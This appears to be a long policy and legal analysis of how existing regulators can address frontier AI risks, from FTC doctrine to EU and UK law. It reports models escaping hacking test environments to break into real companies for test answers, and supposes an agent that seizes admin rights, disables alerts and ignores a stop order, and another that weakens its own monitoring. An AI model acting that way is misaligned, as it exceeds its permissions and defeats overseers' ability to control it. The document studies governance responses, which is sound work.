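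*Jarkesy* would entitle the developer to a jury but wouldn't prevent civil penalties, because the FTC already has to seek those in federal court. If the FTC wanted its in-house judge to hear a case seeking only an order without a penalty, it could argue that a testing requirement is more like the trench safety standard in *Atlas Roofing* than like fraud. That would be risky, since the Supreme Court has criticised *Atlas Roofing* and the Fifth Circuit reads *Jarkesy* broadly.

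*Slaughter* would not give the developer grounds to sue, but it would let a president who disliked the rule replace the commissioners. The new commissioners could stop enforcing the rule immediately, though repealing it would require another rulemaking.

Congress could solve some of these problems with clearer words:

| Problem | What Congress could write | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Major questions doctrine | Developers of models above a stated threshold must pass tests that the FTC sets before release | The FTC would have clear authority to require tests and block a release |
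| Injury to consumers | Injury includes harm to anyone, whether or not they used the model | Victims of an attack would count |
| *AMG* | The FTC may seek refunds directly in court | The FTC would not need an in-house order first |
| *LabMD* | Developers must use the test methods that the FTC publishes and updates | An order could refer to a definite standard |
| *Jarkesy* and *Intuit* | The FTC may propose a penalty, which binds only after the chance of a jury trial | The FTC could make initial findings, as the FCC does |
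| *Slaughter* | The FTC must issue the rule by a fixed date | A court could enforce the deadline, but the president could still dismiss the commissioners |

Congress can change the results of *AMG* and *Loper Bright* by amending the statutes they interpret, but it can only work around *Jarkesy* and *Slaughter*, which interpret the Constitution. Regulation could also face free speech challenges. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that an approval scheme with proper safeguards would probably survive.

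### Whether the rulings restrain agencies or freeze old laws

Supporters of these rulings believe that unelected officials had too much power. *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* (Caruso, 2026) describes people who could set policy, bring cases and judge them "with no meaningful check on their power". The Intuit case gives this some support. After a federal judge refused the FTC's request for an injunction, the agency took the dispute to its own judge, and three commissioners upheld that judge's decision. Another complaint, illustrated by the net neutrality rules, is that internet providers could hardly plan around a statute whose meaning changed with the FCC's majority.

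Critics reply that Congress delegates technical questions because it cannot keep up with them. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that the major questions doctrine forces Congress to speak clearly on the questions it had delegated to agencies, and that courts may weaken regulation in fields they do not understand. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, wrote that some decisions should depend on expertise and the public good, not only on who is in office.

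The rulings only partly freeze old statutes. Section 5 already covers false claims about AI products, because lying to customers is not new. The rulings become an obstacle when an agency wants a new kind of power, such as holding back a product until it passes a test. It is reasonable to want legislators to make that decision, and the delay is tolerable for most products, but it is much harder to accept when the danger might be irreversible. Mark and Scher observe that governments usually respond to new technology after a disaster, as when Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration following a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon.

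The major questions doctrine requires Congress to grant large powers in clear words, but *Slaughter* may make legislators reluctant to do so, because it puts any such power granted to an agency like the FTC under the president's control. Gorsuch points out that a president can veto an attempt to take the power back, so Congress may need a two-thirds majority to recover a power it granted by a simple majority. Legislators who want dangerous models tested may still hesitate to give a president they distrust the power to block a release.

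### When an agency chooses not to act

The FTC's commissioners chose to cancel the order against Rytr without any court requiring it. In *AMG*, by contrast, the Supreme Court held that the FTC had no power to obtain the money it sought. If different commissioners could lawfully have acted, the agency's inaction was a choice, and a change of commissioners may be enough to change the policy. Otherwise the limit comes from the court, and the agency needs a new statute or a new ruling.

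The FTC can still ask a federal court for an injunction against a developer that breaks a specific promise about testing. *Loper Bright*, *AMG* and *Jarkesy* do not prevent this. The commissioners, and now in effect the president, decide whether to sue. The Supreme Court described that decision as lying at the core of executive power, and since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) courts have generally refused to review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

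An agency may also read its statute narrowly and present its own choice as a legal limit, as critics could say the FTC did in Rytr. After *Loper Bright*, courts owe a narrow reading no more deference than a broad one. But a court can correct the reading only in a case that raises it, and a person who wants the FTC to sue an AI developer normally cannot force it to.

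## Catastrophic misuse under existing mandates

Catastrophic misuse usually involves an attacker, an organisation that the attacker harms or steals from, and a developer whose model made the attack easier. Older laws place most of their duties on the attacker and the victim organisation, and many of these duties apply before any harm occurs. The laws require much less of the developer.

### A user who wants a biological weapon

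Suppose a man with some laboratory training asks a chatbot to help him make a biological weapon. Under American federal law, developing, acquiring or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon, or attempting to, carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Britain's Biological Weapons Act 1974 contains a similar ban. Asking questions is not yet developing a weapon, but British law also punishes any conduct in preparation for an act of terrorism. If the police find out about him, he can therefore be prosecuted long before anyone falls ill.

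Biosafety law applies once an attacker needs materials. An American laboratory must register with the government before it holds listed dangerous pathogens or toxins, and it must report any theft. In Britain, the occupier of a building must notify the Home Office before keeping or using a listed pathogen there. These rules control access to materials that a chatbot cannot supply, although they may not cover an unlisted organism. They impose no duties on a company that holds no pathogens, so an AI developer would not have to report a conversation in which its model told a thief what to do with a stolen sample. Public health agencies can trace and isolate people who may be infected, but only after a release.

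Export controls come closer to regulating a model's answers. American export rules cover technical information as well as goods, so a company may need a licence to tell a foreigner how to produce a listed pathogen. But published information is generally exempt, and answering an American in the United States is not an export. It is also unclear whether a developer "exports" an answer that its model composes. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. It did not cover the models' answers, and in May the department announced that it would withdraw the rule.

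The developer's legal position therefore depends mostly on what it knows. If it knowingly helped him, it could be an accomplice. In Britain, anyone with information that they know or believe might help to prevent an act of terrorism must tell the authorities. This duty could apply to staff who read his messages. American law has no general equivalent. Neither accomplice liability nor the British duty requires a developer to read users' messages, so a company that monitors its users takes on a legal risk that a less careful one avoids. British ministers could change this with regulations under section 216A, since terrorism is a priority offence.

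Privacy and consumer law add little. A virus's genome is not personal data, and the FTC's reasoning in Rytr would not apply to a customer who is not deceiving anyone in a market.

### Criminals who attack a hospital

Suppose criminals use a model to find a flaw in a hospital's software, break in and encrypt the patients' records until the hospital pays. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations such as hospitals had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The criminals themselves would clearly be liable under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990. They could get life imprisonment if the attack seriously endangered people, and even obtaining a hacking tool in order to use it is an offence.

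The hospital is a victim, but it has legal duties too. In the EU, three laws divide them up as follows:

| Law | Hospital | Maker of the flawed software | Developer of the AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Must secure patients' data in advance and report a breach within 72 hours, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | None, unless it handles the data | None for this breach |
| NIS2, a cybersecurity directive | Must manage cyber risks in advance and give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours | None, unless it also runs the hospital's systems | None for an attack on someone else |
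| Cyber Resilience Act | None as a buyer | Must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using the flaw | None for flaws in other companies' software |

Under the GDPR, losing access to data counts as a breach, so the hospital may have to report the attack even if nobody copied any records. The developer has no matching duty because it never held the records. The duty falls on those handling the data, regardless of whose product helped the attackers. If the hospital had hired the same developer to summarise patients' notes, and thieves had taken the notes from the developer's servers, the developer would have had to tell the hospital without undue delay.

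Yet the developer may know more about the attack than anyone else. Its records could show which other hospitals the criminals had asked about. The British government is considering whether to close this gap. In October 2026 it said it would look at how serious AI incidents and near misses could be identified and reported under its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect hospitals and other essential services (Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)). It had not decided who would have to report them.

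Developers can also limit access to dangerous abilities. In September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A hospital's regulator can tell the hospital to fix its software faster, but it could not have ordered OpenAI to restrict access.

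### How financial supervisors responded

Financial supervisors had to respond in April 2026, when Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model because criminals might use it for cyberattacks. techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* reports that European supervisors at first relied on their existing cyber-resilience processes, while South Korea's supervisor met security officials from financial firms. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, on the weaknesses Mythos had found. The governor of the Bank of England had requested the briefing but had not ordered it.

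The European Systemic Risk Board (2026), which watches for threats to the EU's whole financial system, described the problem in a formal warning on 25 June. Software makers often get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it. Experts used to need days or weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack, but the latest models can do it in minutes or hours. If many serious flaws come to light at once, a bank must either leave some unfixed or install fixes without testing them properly, which can cause an outage. The Board thought banks could not solve this alone and that AI providers had to be part of the response. But it can only warn and recommend, so it asked authorities to act "within their respective mandates".

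The European Central Bank (ECB) has much stronger powers over the large banks it supervises. *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), a letter of 7 July from the head of its supervisory board to the banks' chief executives, required each bank to submit an action plan by 31 October. The plans had to cover faster repairs, better monitoring and checks on suppliers, among other things. The letter relied on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires financial firms to manage the risks to their computer systems. Another ECB supervisor, Frank Elderson, had already told banks that lack of access to Mythos was no excuse for slow repairs, according to The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security*.

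British authorities were less prescriptive. In May the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury listed steps firms should take under existing resilience rules, and added that their note was "not intended to introduce new expectations". The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said in July that "it's not about issuing edicts", according to Canepa.

The Federal Reserve and another US banking supervisor paused some cyber examinations of the largest banks to give them time to strengthen their systems, according to unnamed sources cited in *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026). There is a reasonable case for the pause, since the same staff often repair the systems and answer the examiners. The ECB postponed a questionnaire for a similar reason, but it demanded a plan in return. The US pause also came at a bad time. A June letter to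 the Treasury secretary, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), complained that the government had slashed the number of bank examiners and was curtailing their powers. Having fewer examiners would create an enforcement gap even where the mandate is adequate.

All these measures applied to banks. The UK's critical third party regime could in principle have applied to an AI developer. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* notes that a parliamentary committee had recommended designating the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. In July the Treasury made its first four designations, which covered the cloud and technology businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle but not OpenAI or Anthropic (FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026)).

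One advantage of regulating the target rather than the developer is that it also helps protect against models from developers that ignore regulators. The European Systemic Risk Board expects attackers to get comparable models eventually, whether through theft, leaks, open access or their own work, and a bank that repairs its software quickly is safer against all of them. But the bank can't install a repair until someone has written it. Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, reports calls for authorities to act on poor patching by big technology firms. Banking supervisors have much less power over these firms than over banks.

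### Weaknesses in widely used cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and lets a browser check that it has reached a bank's real website. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, a newer set of algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers.

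This case has no attacker so far. Testing a model on mathematics is not a crime, though using the result to break into a bank would be. DORA and the GDPR already require banks and hospitals to secure their data suitably, but these institutions can hardly replace an algorithm if nobody tells them it is weak. Much therefore depends on whether the developers were legally required to report the weakness to anyone.

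They "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government. Neither their statement nor the government's cites a law that required this, and the likeliest candidates do not fit:

- Breach and incident laws such as the GDPR and NIS2 apply when something happens to an organisation's data or systems, and a mathematical discovery does neither.
- The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty covers flaws in a manufacturer's own products that attackers are already using.
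- American export rules may restrict sending code-breaking technology abroad or sharing it with foreign staff. They require a licence for the transfer, not a report of the discovery.
- President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did require developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. It relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.
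- An executive order of June 2026 on cryptographic attacks aims to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography, as the NSA, the US agency for codebreaking and secure communications, describes it in a statement with two other bodies. The description mentions no duty on developers to report.

Statutes written for frontier models, such as California's, contain some reporting duties, but neither company cited one. A confidential contract or a classified order could also have required the report, so the public record does not rule out a duty. Still, the evidence suggests that the disclosure was voluntary. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) relays the government's account that the companies came forward to "responsibly disclose" their discoveries. That phrase comes from security researchers' custom of privately telling the people affected before publishing.

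A legal duty to report would have set a deadline and specified who had to be told. The companies say they reported promptly, but they are withholding the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot check. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). British banks use much the same cryptography as American ones, but there is no sign that the companies had to inform the UK. In July, Anthropic had published two other cryptographic attacks because they affected no systems in use (Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026)). In both cases, the developers seem to have largely decided for themselves whom to tell. They chose responsibly, but a developer with different priorities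 could have sold the discovery or kept quiet.

Cybersecurity agencies had limited power to act on the news. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said that the NCSC's deadlines, which include moving the highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, "aren't optional". But the NCSC is an adviser and cannot fine companies that miss them. Another regulator would have to enforce the deadlines by making them a condition of adequate security.

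Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that silence about which algorithms are affected causes panic and could lead to a rushed, disruptive migration. The US government has a process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws, but he thinks it favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the underlying mathematics. The case for secrecy is that naming an algorithm tells attackers where to look. That is a good reason to delay disclosure, but it does not explain why no statute specifies who decides how long the delay should last.

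### What criminal law, tort and security agencies can do

A defender of the present arrangement could reply that these attacks are all already illegal, that victims can sue, and that security agencies exist to stop terrorists and hostile states. This is a good reply for most misuse. If a gang attacks one hospital, its members can go to prison, the hospital can recover, and other hospitals can learn from the attack. Criminal law also applies whichever model the attacker used, including an open-weight model its developer can no longer control.

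Criminal law can act before an attack, because it punishes attempts and preparation. But the police first have to learn of the plan, and the best evidence may be in a developer's records that nobody has read. The threat of prison does little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack, or who works for a government that will protect them. It also puts little pressure on a developer that did not know about the plan.

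Tort law, which lets injured people sue for damages, could put more pressure on developers. A victim might argue that a developer was negligent in releasing a model without reasonable safeguards. The developer would reply that a criminal's deliberate act caused the harm, and that the criminal could have found the same information elsewhere. Even if victims won every case, the damages from a catastrophe could exceed what the developer was able to pay, which would weaken its incentive to take precautions.

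Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion, and its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of enabling an attack that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer cannot pay more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. A $200 million safeguard that removed the risk would be well worth the money for society, but it would cost the developer more than it saved. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance would reduce it, but no insurer could cover $10 trillion. Compensation also cannot bring back people who have died, and courts can rarely be persuaded to stop a release over a danger that has never materialised.

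Security agencies are the best placed of the three to act early. They can watch suspects, warn hospitals and disrupt an attack, and some have technical skills that few regulators can match. In April the British government published an open letter reporting that its AI Security Institute had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had tested before. The finding helped banks and others prepare, but the Institute had no power to stop Anthropic from releasing the model and could only have asked it not to.

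## Loss of control under existing mandates

When an AI system escapes its operators' control, there may be no criminal for the police to arrest, unlike in catastrophic misuse. Most older mandates depend on a customer, a misleading claim or a product on the market, and there may be none of these if the escape happens inside the developer's own laboratory. Even a privacy authority with power over the training data has little say over how the developer contains the finished model.

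Regulators therefore tend to hear of such a failure only when the system affects somebody outside the company, as happened several times in 2026.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, reported that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. During a test of their hacking ability, they had left the closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face to get the answers. OpenAI later found that they had also used four accounts on four other services. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release.

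The announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations, with the earliest cases in April. In the most serious incident, the model obtained login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, its code ran on 15 outside systems, including one belonging to a security company. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

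*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May, and that OpenAI disclosed neither incident until outside researchers had uncovered it. RubyGems' maintainers had suspended new registrations at the time because of apparent malicious activity, according to *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). *Media Monitor* also counts four Anthropic incidents, one more than the company reported in July, and says that Google's Gemini also hacked other companies.

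These incidents were probably near misses rather than full loss of control, because the developers could stop their models once they knew what was happening. OpenAI deactivated the prototype, and Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs. But about three months passed between Anthropic's earliest incident and its review, and until the company knew about the problem, it could not intervene. Anthropic considers its cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. It had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, and they mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise. That account fits most of the runs, but in one incident an older model recognised that its target was real and carried on.

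OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose the break-in at a coding platform. AI laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which *Media Monitor* describes as events that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or that involve deception which materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-in falls far below the first two thresholds. Legislators set them high to spare companies from reporting trivial faults, but as a result states may receive no reports of the events most likely to precede a catastrophe.

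American authorities have had to use other powers. The FTC sent its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic under consumer law. Jordan Mills reports in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (2026) that California's attorney general has opened an inquiry, prompted by the Hugging Face break-in and a later one at an Australian government health website. Members of Congress have also started inquiries.

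### Systems used only inside a company

A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. The model might write the company's code, run experiments or help train its successor. OpenAI described its prototype as more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model it named in the Hugging Face incident. Both companies had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure everything the models could do. There are good reasons for testing this way, but it means the most capable systems may be running with the fewest restrictions where regulators have the least power.

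Suppose a developer uses a model internally to maintain its monitoring software, and the model gradually makes that software worse at detecting the model's own mistakes. No outsider has lost anything, and the developer may not know. If the developer has sold shares to the public, securities law may require it to tell investors about serious risks to the business, but investors mainly need to know what the failure could cost them. The developer could meet that need with a frank warning, without fixing the monitoring.

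In Britain, the closest existing law may be the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. It requires employers to run their business so that, as far as reasonably practicable, they do not expose members of the public to risks to their health or safety. The prosecution need not show that anyone fell ill. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the Science Museum's conviction over legionella bacteria in its cooling system, without proof that any passer-by had breathed them in. The Health and Safety Executive can also order a dangerous activity to stop.

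The Executive would struggle to persuade a court that a laboratory running a poorly contained model resembles a building with a contaminated cooling tower. Scientists know how legionella spreads and whom it makes ill, whereas an inspector would have to explain how a particular model might injure somebody. A model that hacks a website for test answers does not put anyone's health at risk. Even if a court accepted the argument, the Executive would need staff who could judge whether a test environment was secure, and might be unable to enforce its mandate without them.

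### Whether hacking law already applies

If a person had broken into Hugging Face, the police would have had an obvious crime to investigate. iTnews' *Former US regulator says AI companies not exempt from current law* reports one former official's view that a company has the same obligations when it uses an AI agent. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) draws a similar lesson from a US appeals court ruling, that the person behind an AI agent might violate hacking law even though the agent itself cannot.

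The difficulty is proving what that person intended. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main American hacking statute, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, points out that such laws assume a human intended to break in. A prosecutor could argue that the companies intended their models to hack, since that was the purpose of the tests. The companies would answer that they had authorised attacks only on imaginary targets. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, which is good evidence that nobody there meant it to attack a real business. Britain's Computer Misuse Act poses much the same problem, because the defendant must know that the access is unauthorised.

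A second escape would look worse for a developer than the first, because after July 2026 no large developer can say it never imagined a model leaving a test environment. But a statute that requires intent does not cover a developer that only knew an escape might happen, even if it was grossly careless.

Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, quotes Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, who compares the developer to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. Nelson says the owner is responsible even without wanting the tiger to hurt anyone. The comparison suits a claim for damages better than a prosecution. Courts have long made the keepers of dangerous animals pay for injuries regardless of intent, and they could develop a similar rule for AI agents or ask whether the developer took reasonable care. A judge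 may soon consider some of these questions, because OpenAI faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks (Kovacs, 2026). Hugging Face itself has chosen not to sue. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

Consumer law avoids the problem of intent, because a practice can be unfair even if the company meant no harm. But in the Wyndham case, careless security exposed the data of the hotel group's own guests, whereas OpenAI's models broke into another company. An escape whose only harm was a business's lost time and money might not count as substantial injury to consumers.

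Whether privacy law applied would depend on what data the models found. If the database that Claude reached contained customers' names, its owner might have to report a breach, even though it learned of the intrusion only from Anthropic. Anthropic might also have duties regarding any names its model had copied. If the database contained only factory measurements, neither company would have any duty under privacy law, even though the model had behaved in the same way.

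Mills reports that US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the hacking statute to "AI agent operators". *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a wider debate over whether to use the existing statute, FTC rules or a new federal law. Extending the statute would make it easier to punish a developer after a break-in, but it would not help with a model that misbehaved entirely on its developer's own computers, since the developer is authorised to use those.

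### The European inquiries and the research exemption

The EU's AI Act covers the models themselves. It requires developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce the risks they pose, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the Office was hiring 38 more people to monitor AI companies and that the Commission could interview the companies' staff during investigations.

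The Commission began by sending requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia in late August (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Office was asking about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. A lawyer told The Next Web that a company can be fined solely for refusing such a request or giving misleading answers.

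Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies to its questions, which included whether the incidents had affected any organisation based in the EU. The German wiki is an obvious candidate. If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

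Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, and the cases may depend on the answer. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service.

Lawyers who think the exemption applies have the plainer reading. Both companies were testing models, and testing is listed in the article. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, which describes OpenAI's prototype well. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses this phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory. An accidental escape hardly fits, because OpenAI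 and Anthropic had planned to keep their models inside.

The reading of the Act that favours the Commission is based on developers' duties. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act partly supports this view. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may arise from a model's development, sale or use. If everything before release were exempt, the word "development" would have little effect. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose but are not binding on their own, discusses models that a company uses only internally and adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

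The exemption covers work done before a model reaches the market, so it should not protect tests on a model that customers could already buy. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale when it broke into Hugging Face, the Commission has a much better case over that model than over the prototype that took part in the same break-in. For the prototype, the Commission would probably have to argue that developing it was part of developing a model OpenAI sells. That would be hard to show, because OpenAI says it never meant to release the prototype.

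The companies may have a second defence, that the known break-ins at Hugging Face and at the three organisations Anthropic identified happened before the provision on fines took effect. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but European law generally forbids penalties that did not exist at the time of the offence, and the provision on fines took effect only on 2 August 2026. The Commission could respond by examining whether the companies' precautions have been adequate since that date, using the earlier incidents as evidence of what they should have known.

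Both readings have drawbacks as policy. If the exemption covers everything before release, a developer can avoid supervision of its riskiest work by doing it early. But if every failed test could lead to a fine, developers might test less or look less hard for past escapes. Anthropic found its three incidents because it decided to search for them. The Commission could make developers less reluctant to test and search by fining them less if they disclose incidents promptly. The EU's Court of Justice would ultimately have to settle what the exemption means.

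### The British clause on AI agents

The British government has turned to a cybersecurity bill. On 12 October 2026, AI minister Narayan told Parliament that the country could not rely solely on developers to assess their own risks (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The AI Security Institute was testing new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the government had gained access to the most powerful unreleased models through talks with the companies and the US government. Officials were also planning how to respond if an AI agent caused serious harm.

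On 26 October the House of Lords agreed to add a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers make regulations about incidents attributable to "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. The clause addresses the risk unusually directly, because ministers would not need to find that an incident involved personal data, a deceived customer or a criminal.

The clause applies only to regulated persons. Under the Bill, which updates Britain's 2018 network security rules, these are, broadly, organisations that provide essential services such as energy, transport, healthcare and drinking water, along with data centres and certain digital and IT service providers. A regulator can also designate a supplier to one of these organisations as critical. An AI developer does not become a regulated person simply by training a powerful model.

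Like section 216A of the Online Safety Act, the clause gives ministers a power to make regulations and imposes no duties until they do. The regulations would have to settle, for instance, how much control an operator must lose before an event counts, whether near misses count, and how quickly someone must report an event.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the power very broadly, as allowing the government to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, make developers test their models, and impose sanctions on those that refuse. Smith argues that if an energy company uses an AI model, the Bill could cover the model's developer as a critical supplier, even if the energy company built its system on an open-weight model. The government has said that the clause is not a general framework for regulating AI.

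Both can be partly right, because much depends on which suppliers are designated as critical. Under the Bill, a critical supplier must provide goods or services directly to a regulated organisation, and a failure in the supplier's systems must be able to disrupt an essential service with serious effects on the economy or daily life. A foreign developer whose model controls a large water company's pumps could well meet that test, but one whose chatbot helps the company answer letters could not. If the company bought the model through a cloud provider, the cloud provider would be the direct supplier. Smith's open-weight example is the least convincing, because a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download may have no dealings with the company that uses it and no systems that the company depends on.

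So the clause could cover some foreign developers without creating a general law on AI. It would still give ministers wide discretion over those it covered. Smith has a good point about scrutiny, because the government introduced the clause about a week before the last main opportunity to amend the Bill in the Lords. After the vote on 26 October, the Bill still needed a third reading in the Lords and, because it had started in the Commons, the Commons' agreement to the new clause before it could become law.

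Smith also worries that regulation will delay access to new models, citing a finding that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. The UK had no general AI law to cause those delays, so its figure is weak evidence of how much delay this clause would add. A developer might still decide that supplying a few British water companies did not justify undergoing an inspection.

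PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in developing the most advanced AI, criticised the original Bill in evidence submitted in January. It objected that the Bill measured incidents by their effects, such as the number of users affected and the length of the disruption, and ignored whether an AI system had failed in a new way. It also found that nothing required anyone to pass reports of such failures to the AI Security Institute, the body best able to spot a pattern. The new clause could answer the first objection, depending on the regulations, but the second would need a separate duty to share information.

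### The same failure in a laboratory and a water company

Suppose an AI agent is assigned to keep a computer network running. One night it gives itself administrator rights, turns off the alerts that would have warned the staff, and ignores an order to stop. Engineers need six hours to shut it down. The agent does not touch any personal data or break into anyone else's computers.

In the first version, the loss of control happens in a developer's London laboratory, on the network where the company tests an unreleased model. In the second, it happens at a water company that serves a million people, and 300,000 of them lose their supply.

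| Question | Laboratory | Water company |
|---|---|---|
| Did the operator have a legal duty to guard against this? | Perhaps a general health and safety duty, if the agent could have endangered people | Yes, it must manage risks to the systems on which the water supply depends |
| Must it report the incident? | Probably not | Yes, because the effect on the supply was significant |
| Who can inspect? | The AI Security Institute, if the company agrees | The Drinking Water Inspectorate, on the government's behalf |
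| Who can order the operator to fix its safeguards? | Perhaps the Health and Safety Executive | The Inspectorate |
| Who can make the developer change the model? | Nobody in the UK, and the EU's AI Office only if the research exemption does not apply | Nobody directly, though the water company may have rights under its contract |
| What could the new clause add? | Nothing, unless the developer is a regulated person | Specific duties for AI agents, and perhaps powers over the developer as a critical supplier |

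The water company's duty to report depends on customers having lost water. If its engineers had switched to manual pumping within ten minutes, nobody would have lost water and the company might not have had to report anything under the 2018 rules, even though the agent had ignored the same order. PauseAI UK warned that an operator with no fallback has an incentive to leave a compromised system running, because shutting it down would cut off the service. Without manual pumping, the Inspectorate would also have to choose between leaving the agent connected and cutting off the water.

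Suppose the two incidents involved the same model, and the laboratory incident happened six months earlier. The developer would have known its agent could ignore an order to stop, and could have sold it to the water company without telling any British regulator. Regulations under the new clause might require a critical supplier to report such a failure. But a regulator can designate the developer as a critical supplier only once an essential service depends on it, and the developer had not yet supplied the agent to anybody when it failed in the laboratory.

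## Wider mandates or a dedicated frontier regulator

A British regulator that heard about the agent's failure in the laboratory would still have had no clear power to stop the developer from selling it. Cases like this have led legislators in several countries to propose a regulator whose mandate explicitly covers frontier models. The argument for one has four premises:

1. Every mandate needs a trigger.
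2. Some frontier risks trigger no existing mandate.
3. Regulators who coordinate cannot create a power that none of them holds.
4. Some harms are irreversible, so it is too late to act after the event.

### Testing the four premises

No regulator has power over everything, so every mandate needs a trigger, meaning a condition that brings a case under the regulator's authority. A frontier regulator would need one too, and some existing triggers are already very broad, since nearly every chatbot processes personal data and every paid model has a customer. Laws on frontier models usually start from the number of computing operations used in training. Neither that number nor an email address in the training data proves that a model can design a weapon, though computing power does at least tend to rise with a model's abilities. A trigger should be judged by how closely it tracks the danger, whoever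 the regulator is.

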